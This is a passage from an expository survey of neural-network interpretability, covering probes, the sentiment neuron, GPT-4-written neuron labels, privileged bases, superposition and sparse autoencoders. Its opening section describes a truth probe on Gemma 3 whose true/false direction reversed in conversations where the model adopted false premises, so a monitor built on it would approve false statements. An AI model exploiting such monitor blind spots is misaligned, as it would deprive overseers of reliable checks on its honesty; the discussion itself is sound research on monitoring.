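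What a direction inside a model represents can change even within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 model to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured its success by the margin, which is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. For example, the true answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" is no. If the probe scores "no" at 3 and "yes" at −2, the margin is 5. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, the margin is −2, which means the false answer now lies further along the "factual" direction.

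This reversal happened after the team told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few deliberately wrong answers. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day, and tested it in conversations where the model claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. The new probe still worked fairly well on basic science questions. But on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it again swapped true and false answers.

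This case may differ from neuron 221 because the direction may have kept a stable meaning, such as "what counts as true in this conversation", while the model changed which statements it treated as true. The stability of the unrelated questions fits this explanation, and Lampinen and colleagues suggested that the model might be playing a role that the conversation calls for. But the label "factual" would still mislead anyone who used the direction to check whether the model's statements were true. A monitor built on it would approve false statements in the conversations where the model had started to make them.

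## Do labels for neurons in language models survive testing?

The best-known labelled neuron in a language model is the sentiment neuron, whose value is high when a review is positive and low when it is negative. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found it at OpenAI and described it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They spent a month training an LSTM with 4,096 units solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They summarized each text using the units' values at the end of it, each squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. When they trained a simple classifier on these summaries to tell positive reviews from negative ones, they noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others.

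They tested the unit on film reviews from the website IMDB. A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%. The label therefore still held when the data changed from product reviews to film reviews, while neuron 221 in BERT seemed to change its meaning from one dataset to the next. The change was small, however, since both datasets consist of reviews.

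The team also showed that the neuron affects the text the network generates. The network produced favourable reviews when they held the neuron at 1 and complaints when they held it at −1. Some of the complaints included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The team published samples but did not measure how often setting the neuron produced the intended sentiment.

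OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the result, said that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal". The IMDB figures support a weaker claim, that the neuron is nearly sufficient for judging sentiment, because the other 4,095 neurons could carry the same information.

### Taking the sentiment neuron away

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest checked what information the other neurons in OpenAI's released network contain. They trained the classifier on all the neurons, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. They did this for four collections of reviews, three of which consist of short texts.

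| Neurons given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered performance by more than 0.7 percentage points. That neuron alone did almost as well as the full set on IMDB, the dataset OpenAI had used to compare the two, but about three points worse on each of the other datasets.

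Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and gave each classifier 100 neurons chosen at random. Most of the classifiers beat the sentiment neuron. This could happen even if the sentiment neuron were by far the best single neuron, because a hundred weak clues can add up to more than one strong clue. Suppose 101 neurons each point to the right answer only 56% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them would be right about 89% of the time, slightly more often than the sentiment neuron on these sentences. Real neurons make overlapping mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration. However, Donnelly and Roegiest also found that some other single neurons did nearly as well as the sentiment neuron.

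These experiments removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs but left the LSTM intact. An LSTM's units influence one another at every step, so the neuron could have passed its information to the others while the network was reading. The results show that information about sentiment is spread over many neurons by the end of a review, but they don't show whether the network would predict text equally well without the sentiment neuron. Testing that would require ablating the neuron while the network reads. The results are therefore consistent with OpenAI's demonstration that the neuron can control the tone of a review.

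Another of the pair's experiments suggests that "sentiment of the latest words" is probably a more accurate label than "sentiment of the review". They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank. Accuracy with all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, as expected from a classifier that calls almost everything positive. When they averaged the neurons' values over the whole text instead of taking the final ones, accuracy with the added word was 89.13%. The final values therefore seem to reflect the last few words much more than the whole review. The pair didn't run this test on the sentiment neuron alone, but Radford and colleagues had already described that neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

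### Removing sentiment from a running model

In newer language models, researchers have removed sentiment while the model was running. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Pythia that separates positive from negative text. They used film reviews generated from a template, with just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average hidden state at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones.

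The team then had Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only sentences that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the sentiment direction from the hidden state of every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

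The two experiments differ in more than whether they removed a neuron or a direction, so together they don't show that directions matter and single neurons don't. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained their classifier after removing the neuron, so it could learn to use the remaining information. Tigges and colleagues did not retrain Pythia after removing the direction. They also removed the direction throughout the model, so earlier layers couldn't pass it to later ones, and they used a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the model's answers. A fair comparison would delete the sentiment neuron from the running LSTM, or retrain a classifier on Pythia's hidden states after removing the direction.

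The five methods gave similar directions, but some of those directions influenced the model much more than others. The best direction for detecting sentiment is apparently not the best one for changing what the model does. In one test on Pythia-1.4b, the team took pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped their values along a direction in a single layer. This reversed the model's judgment in 53.5% of cases with the direction chosen for its effect on answers, but in only 16.8% with the direction from a trained classifier. When the team used the same two methods on a smaller model to tell positive words from negative ones in ordinary web text, the classifier's direction was slightly more accurate, at 89% against 86%.

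### Information a neuron carries and information the model uses

Researchers often look for important neurons by training a classifier, or probe, on a model's activations and seeing which neurons get the largest weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, did this with LSTM-based translation systems. For example, a probe trained on about 2,000 neurons in the part of the system that reads the input sentence correctly predicted the part of speech of 93.5% of English words.

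They ranked the neurons by the probe's weights and set all but the top 10% to zero, without retraining the probe. Accuracy fell to 69.8%. With only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%, so the probe relied on its top-ranked neurons. But a new probe trained on the bottom 10% alone reached 80.6%, compared with 89.1% for one trained on the top 10%. The lowest-ranked neurons therefore carried a good deal of information about parts of speech that the original probe made little use of. A language model can likewise fail to use information that its neurons carry.

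Even 93.5% is only slightly above the 91.6% baseline from giving every word its most common part of speech without looking at the sentence. A probe could therefore do well by recognising words, even if no neuron represented "verb" or "noun" as such.

When the team deleted neurons from the translation system itself, the probe's highly ranked neurons were not the most important. The team also ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of some neuron in another system, trained separately on different data. Deleting neurons in the probe's part-of-speech order damaged translations less than deleting the closest matches first, but more than deleting the poorest matches first.

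In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) explicitly distinguished the information a model encodes from the information it uses, and showed how probing can confuse the two. They tested neuron rankings on a multilingual version of BERT, using attributes such as tense, number and grammatical gender. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one kind of probe could do better with randomly chosen neurons, or even with the supposedly worst ones, than another kind did with the neurons it ranked highest. A high score may therefore reflect the probe more than the neurons. One of the probes also tended to memorise which words had which label.

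The pair then changed the neurons and looked at the words BERT produced. In their most striking example, they picked the 50 hidden-state coordinates (out of 768) at BERT's second layer whose averages differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words. Setting these to zero caused errors on only 1% of words, while shifting them towards the values typical of the other gender caused errors on 49%. In 37% of all cases, BERT produced the right word in the wrong gender, as if "pequeño" had become "pequeña".

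Deletion alone would have suggested that BERT doesn't use these neurons, which the second result makes hard to believe. But the shifts were much larger than the deletions. If the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine ones, setting it to zero changes its value for a typical masculine word by 0.2. Antverg and Belinkov instead added eight times the difference between the averages, which in this example would be 2.4 and would raise the neuron to 2.6, far above its usual value for a feminine word. Shifts this large show that the neurons can change the gender of BERT's output, but they may exaggerate how much BERT depends on the neurons for ordinary text. The kind of error is better evidence than the number of errors, because an arbitrary change of that size would be unlikely to alter mostly the gender and leave the word intact.

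The pair also concluded that ranking neurons by the difference between averages is better than probes at finding the neurons BERT uses. This comparison was not quite fair, because the size of each shift depended on the same difference, so the neurons this method ranked highest also received the largest shifts.

### Labels written by GPT-4

Labelling neurons by hand is slow, so in 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short labels for about 300,000 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then tested each label by using it to guess how active the neuron would be on each token in some passages of text. The label's score was the correlation between these guesses and the neuron's real activations.

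For example, suppose a neuron labelled "days of the week" outputs 5 on "Tuesday", 10 on "Friday" and 0 on the other three words of a five-word passage. If GPT-4 predicts 10 for "Tuesday", 5 for "Friday" and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.69. Predictions of 1 for "Tuesday", 2 for "Friday" and 0 for the rest would give a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

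Huang and colleagues applied their two tests, described at the start of this account, to these best-scoring labels. They first pointed out that a bad label can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues had computed each score from ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong only on passages that contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label will almost always get the same score as a correct one.

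### Do the neurons fire when their labels say they should?

Huang and colleagues therefore searched for mistakes directly. They randomly sampled 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and use them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words or phrases. They also searched a large collection of text for other things that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

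They summarised the results as precision and recall, treating the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Precision is the share of inputs named by the label that make the neuron fire. Recall is the share of inputs that make the neuron fire that the label names. (Gale and colleagues, in their work on image networks, treated the neuron as a prediction of the class, so the two terms had the opposite roles there.)

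Suppose the label is "days of the week", and the test includes 20 sentences that mention a day. The neuron fires on the day in 12 of them, so precision is 12/20, or 0.6. It also fires in 12 other sentences on words that have nothing to do with days. The label therefore covers 12 of the 24 sentences in which the neuron fires, so recall is 12/24, or 0.5. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55.

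The real labels did about as well as this invented one, with an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. On average, more than a third of the inputs that a label picked out did not make the neuron fire, and the label missed half of the inputs that did. The real neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

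The labels still did far better than chance, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero. The test was also strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4's labels mostly describe what activates a neuron strongly, and a neuron can respond weakly to many other things. A higher threshold would probably improve recall, but it would lower precision, because fewer of the inputs a label names would count as making the neuron fire.

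Many of the labels are vague. More than 30% of those that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, pasta, or every Italian dish. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their test, so this vagueness doesn't explain the low scores, but it would be a problem for anyone relying on such a label. They suggested that explanations might work better in a programming language than in English.

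A label that lists several meanings could avoid some of these errors. If the invented neuron's other 12 responses were all to names of cities, the label "days of the week and names of cities" would raise recall from 0.5 to 1. But it could also lower precision, because the neuron might respond to only a few cities, so judging a longer label requires both recall and precision. The same is true of labels for the learned features that researchers now mostly study instead of neurons.

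### Does changing the labelled neurons change the model's answers?

A label with an F1 score of 0.56 might still identify neurons that matter to the model's output. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depend on common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. These tasks included completing "The capital of Canada is" and putting a verb in the past tense. For each task, they selected the neurons whose labels best matched the concept and replaced their activations with those from a different prompt, as in the earlier example about years.

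Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those chosen by labels about numbers had more effect, but still much less than neurons chosen, regardless of label, because their activity best tracked the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this last method accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

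The other method's success shows that the layer contained neurons with a disproportionate influence on these tasks that the labels failed to identify. The comparison favours the other method, though, because it chose neurons using the test inputs themselves. A neuron labelled "numbers" may also affect some task the team didn't try, since a first-layer neuron that detects digits and a later one that compares quantities could get the same label. But on most of these tasks, editing the model by changing neurons with the relevant labels would have worked no better than changing neurons picked at random.

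### Neurons that recur, and neurons chosen by their effects

The evidence for single neurons is better when researchers choose them in other ways, such as by looking for neurons that recur when a network is trained again. Dalvi and colleagues trained three translation systems for each pair of languages, each on a different third of the data, and ranked the neurons in one system by how closely their activity matched a neuron in another. Deleting the top 50, or 2.5% of the neurons, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 scale, while deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Rankings based on how much a neuron's activity varied, or how far it was from the average, picked out less important neurons, so the result isn't only due to the top neurons being unusually active.

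Several of the recurring neurons had simple labels. Some tracked a word's position in the sentence, with strongly negative activations at the beginning and strongly positive ones at the end. Others corresponded to punctuation or conjunctions. These neurons have clear labels and belong to a group that the system demonstrably depends on. The team's more specific labels look less secure. The ten words that most activated the "month" neuron included "presidential", and those for the "negation" neuron included "appeal".

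The sentiment neuron also recurs across training runs. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the OpenAI network and found one, as engineers at Nvidia had before them. In both cases the neuron's activation was high for negative text and low for positive text, the reverse of the original. The first sentiment neuron was therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but these results don't show whether the network needs it.

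Researchers also choose neurons by what they add to the model's later calculations. Neo and colleagues, for example, studied "next-token neurons", which are labeled by the words they promote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, used a related method to find neurons behind emotional writing in the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They had the model respond to everyday events in six emotions, such as anger and fear, and computed a direction for each emotion at each layer. They then ranked neurons by how far each pushed the hidden state along that direction.

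Setting the top two to four neurons in each layer to zero produced most of the drop in the emotion's score, and zeroing as many as 128 per layer added little. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The score measures how far the hidden states lie along the emotion directions, not how emotional the text is. For example, if a neuron adds 0.5 along the "anger" direction per unit of activation and its activation is 3, zeroing it lowers the score at that layer by 1.5. The way the team selected the neurons therefore guaranteed some drop. The more informative results are that so few neurons produced most of the effect and that the selection still worked on events the team hadn't used to find them.

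The same team also changed the emotion in the model's text by adding activity to a selected set of neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), without asking the model for any emotion. Another language model judged that 99.65% of the responses expressed the intended emotion. This is a stronger result than a drop in the score, but the set was much larger, with an average of ten components for each of the model's 56 attention and feed-forward blocks. The neurons in these sets overlapped very little between emotions, which suggests that many were fairly specific. The experiment shows that these components together are enough to produce an emotion, but it doesn't show whether the model could still write angrily without the few neurons at the top of the list.

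Earlier in 2025, Lee and colleagues had used activation patterns to look for "emotion neurons". According to Wang and colleagues, silencing those neurons had inconsistent or trivial effects. The two studies are hard to compare because the earlier one was about recognising emotions in text and the later one was about expressing them. But the difference in how they chose neurons may also matter, because a neuron can respond strongly to angry text without contributing to an angry reply.

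## Why might a neuron be the wrong unit to interpret?

In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in its neurons, so finding a pattern for a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is special. Two teams had already made the same comparison in image networks and reached opposite conclusions.

### Neurons against random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the handwritten digits that most activated individual units of a small network. One unit's top digits shared a round stroke at the bottom, and another's shared a diagonal line. The team then gave every unit in the layer a random weight and collected the digits with the highest weighted sums. These also shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left. Photographs run through AlexNet gave similar results.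 The team concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning, and that individual units are no better than random mixtures of units.

They judged the pictures by eye and reported no counts, so a moderate difference between units and random directions could easily have escaped them.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured each unit's overlap with 1,197 annotated concepts, from colours to whole scenes. They treated a unit as "on" only at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. They then counted the concepts that at least one unit matched.

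They applied this to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and again after a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. The rotation reduced the number of different concepts that units matched by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and classify every picture as before. The network's accuracy therefore didn't depend on having interpretable units, but training had produced them anyway. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, found a significant drop in the number of concepts in two versions of AlexNet.

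Both results can be right because a short list of top pictures is a much easier test than overlap. Suppose a collection has 200,000 image patches, including 1,000 of cats and 1,000 of cars. Neuron A's outputs are spread evenly from 5 to 10 for cats and are 0 for everything else. Neuron B responds the same way to cars. In the direction 0.8 × A + 0.6 × B, cats score from 4 to 8 and cars from 3 to 6. The top 500 patches are all cats, so someone who looked at only the first ten would probably call it a cat direction. But the top 0.5% is 1,000 patches, of which about 714 are cats and 286 are cars. The direction's overlap with "cat" is therefore 714/1,286, or 0.56, compared with 1 for neuron A. A random rotation mixes 256 units instead of two, so the overlap can fall much further.

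*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesised images, reports that in its authors' experience random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that deleting neurons reduced accuracy on particular classes more than deleting random directions did. Neurons therefore do seem to be special directions, at least in image networks.

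### Why the axes can matter

The usual explanation is that these networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive sums of 1 and −1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so they output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the sums become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The rotation changes the result, so the network treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

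In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis and argue that it encourages features, the properties of the input that a network represents, to line up with neurons. One plausible reason is that if a feature has its own neuron, the cut-off at zero can remove weak evidence for that feature without affecting any other. This is only an incentive, and features may still lie along other directions.

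A transformer's hidden state has no activation function acting on each coordinate. The model's components read from it and write to it through weighted sums, so in theory one could rotate the whole hidden state, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes, which would exclude the "neurons" of the BERT study.

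The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden-state coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. This would be very unlikely if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

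The team measured this using kurtosis, which requires no cut-off for "extreme" and is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. For example, a list of 99 values of 1 or −1 and a single value of 20 has a kurtosis of over 60. Features in random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were tied to the coordinates.

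The team looked for the cause by elimination. Transformers rescale their hidden states with layer normalization, which treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. A version without this property still produced outliers. Limited numerical precision was another possible cause, but rotating the trained model hardly changed its performance. Models trained with fixed rotations between the hidden state and the layers did as well as ordinary ones, and their hidden states had a kurtosis of about 3, so a transformer doesn't need special coordinates to work well.

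The remaining suspected cause was Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales the updates to each weight separately, though Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proved this. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with a simpler algorithm that lacks this scaling, and the special coordinates did not appear. This supports the explanation, though only in a very small model.

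None of this shows that the coordinates have meanings. An outlier coordinate is statistically unusual, but it may not correspond to any concept.

We can combine the image and BERT results only to a limited extent because they concern different kinds of axes. Morcos and colleagues deleted units that each had their own nonlinearity, while Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled hidden-state coordinates. We have much less reason to expect hidden-state coordinates to be meaningful, so it isn't surprising that BERT's did no better than random directions. That result doesn't show that image units or BERT's feed-forward neurons would do as badly. Likewise, the success of image units in Network Dissection doesn't make it likely that hidden-state coordinates have stable meanings.

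But the choice of axes can't explain all the failures. GPT-2 XL's feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis, and GPT-4's best labels for them still missed half of the inputs that made them fire. The scene classifier also applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately, yet its "pool table" unit became a "horse" unit on other pictures.

### Neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to activate it contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it responds to each separately rather than to a shared feature, such as a pair of round shiny things. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had earlier synthesised images for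 an AlexNet unit and repeatedly got a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to use a network's weights to work out what it computes. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher can't examine separately.

Such neurons seem to be common, although estimates depend heavily on the method. Geva and colleagues, cited in the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active for positive film reviews with the 30% most active for negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity. This is weak evidence,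 because some neurons are probably active for most text, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both sets.

Olah and colleagues also found a clue to how polysemantic neurons arise. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the weights spread the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. So the network separated cars from dogs, then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues suggested that this arrangement, which they called superposition, saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

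### More features than neurons

A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. But a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the overlaps can be small.

To find out whether training produces superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues built networks small enough to understand completely. They invented features that were each absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the originals:

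h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

x is the list of features, h is the shorter list, and each column of the weight matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature. To reconstruct a feature, the network computes how far h lies along that feature's direction, adds a bias from b, and applies ReLU. Training penalised errors on some features more than on others.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

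Sparsity matters because the overlaps do the most harm when several features are present at once. If each of five features is independently present half the time, two or more are present in 81% of cases. If each is present 10% of the time, this falls to 8%. Sparsity therefore makes the harm rare while keeping the benefit of storing the extra features. ReLU then removes much of the remaining interference by cutting off small or negative values.

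### Five features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons have to represent five subjects in text. We place the subjects at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, and turn it so that songs line up with neuron 1. Each subject is either absent or present at strength 1, and adds these amounts to the neurons:

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | 0.31 | 0.95 |
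| Recipes | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Illnesses | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Football | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The next layer can detect songs by taking neuron 1's value, subtracting 0.31, replacing negative results with zero, and dividing by 0.69. A song gives 1, and every other subject on its own gives 0. The next layer can detect the other four subjects the same way along their own directions, so two neurons can represent five subjects perfectly if only one is present at a time. But a sentence about the date of a football match puts neuron 1 at 0.62, so the calculation for songs gives 0.45 even though no song is present.

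Suppose a researcher labels neuron 1 from its top examples. In a corpus with all five subjects, the top examples are about songs, so the researcher calls it the "song neuron". In a corpus without songs, the top examples are about dates and football, which each activate the neuron at 0.31. The researcher might then call it a "football season" neuron, or a "date" neuron if football is missing too. The activation values would reveal the mistake, since they peak at 0.31 instead of 1, but a list of top sentences doesn't include those values.

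Deleting neuron 1 would also mislead the researcher. The song signal disappears, but neuron 2 still carries part of the signal for the other four subjects. If the next layer's weights are unchanged, that layer detects dates and football at 0.86 of their former strength, but recipes and illnesses at only 0.05. Removing the "song neuron" therefore harms recipes nearly as much as songs, although recipes never appear among its top examples. In a larger network, the damage to each feature could be tiny. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, deleting one weakens its signal by just 1%.

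Superposition could explain both why labels change between datasets and why deleting a labelled neuron often does little. But Bolukbasi and colleagues did not offer this explanation for their results, and redundancy without superposition could also make deletions harmless. Some features aren't spread thinly across neurons, since deleting a single bed unit lowered AlexNet's accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points.

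Another toy experiment fits the BERT results more closely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave a network ten dimensions to represent two sets of ten features, where features in the same set always appeared together. The network placed the features within each set almost at right angles, so the overlaps were between the sets. If real networks do the same, a corpus that contains only one set would show no sign of superposition. A direction could cleanly track one concept in that corpus and a different concept in a corpus that contains the other set. This closely resembles what Bolukbasi and colleagues called a dataset-level concept.

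Results from the toy model may not carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and that the neat shapes might be partly peculiar to their model. The model also applies no nonlinearity to its hidden numbers, so the pentagon can sit at any angle to the axes. In the example, we chose the angle that lines songs up with neuron 1. The model's hidden layer is therefore more like BERT's hidden state than the units of an image network, where ReLU would also set the negative values for recipes and illnesses to zero.

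### Other reasons for a confusing neuron

A neuron can be polysemantic even if there are enough neurons for every feature. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating the features' directions away from the neurons' axes is sufficient. For example, suppose two neurons represent songs and recipes as perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the axes. Songs add 0.71 to both neurons, while recipes add 0.71 to neuron 1 and subtract 0.71 from neuron 2. Neuron 1 responds equally to both subjects, but a weighted sum of the two neurons recovers either subject perfectly because the directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between features' directions, not by what single neurons respond to.

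Neurons can also acquire several meanings by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who argue that this can happen even when a network has room for one neuron per feature. A neuron's random starting weights may put it close to two features, and training may then leave it representing both. If each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs of features to share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused. The Alignment Forum post similarly reports that, in small experiments, even networks wide enough to solve the task perfectly did not learn one feature per neuron.

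Features might not be directions either. If direction alone determined meaning, scaling up a layer's activations should strengthen what the layer represents without changing it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that in a nonlinear network, this scaling can switch later neurons on or off. According to the Alignment Forum post, the same study found that scaling one layer of InceptionV1 changed what later layers represented. The post's author still thinks directions account for most of what networks represent, because methods that rely on them work so often.

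Some neurons in language models may seem to mix concepts only because a word can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity overlook whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and about loans may only be detecting the word.

Finally, a neuron may respond to a single concept for which the researcher has no word. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post imagines someone who knows little physics studying a direction that tracks entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that the direction is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found a real case in InceptionV1, where some neurons puzzled them until they noticed that each responds to fine detail on one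 side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. This helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Network Dissection would not count such a neuron as interpretable unless someone had annotated that pattern.

These explanations call for different remedies. If a neuron represents an unfamiliar concept, researchers can keep the neuron as the unit but need a better description of it. If features are only rotated away from the neurons, researchers can look for a new set of axes, with no more axes than neurons. Superposition requires a method that can find more directions than neurons, such as a sparse autoencoder, because no rotation of 100 neurons gives 1,000 features separate axes. The post gives no demonstration of polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and suggests that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemantic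 neurons that researchers see.

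## What replaced neurons, and does it pass the same tests?

Since 2023, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has been the most popular method for finding more directions in a layer than it has neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them much as they used to label neurons. A feature's label can therefore fail as a neuron's could, either because it doesn't hold on new inputs or because the model doesn't use the feature.

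### From activations to features

To train an SAE, researchers run text through a language model, record one layer's activations at millions or billions of tokens, and teach the SAE to reproduce them. The language model itself doesn't change. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE that processes a list of activations, x, in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

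x̂ = W_d f + b_d

In the first line, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature and replaces negative results with zero. The resulting list, f, shows how active each feature is. In the second line, the decoder multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_d, and adds up the results. This gives x̂, the reconstruction of x. The b terms are learned constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of

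loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the activity of all the features, which favors descriptions that use few of them. The researcher sets the strength of this second term, λ. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

In the earlier example, where two neurons represent five subjects, a sentence about recipes gives activations of −0.81 and 0.59. An SAE that has learned the five directions can reproduce these values exactly with "recipes" at 1, or with "dates" and "illnesses" both at 1.62. The activities add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the correct description.

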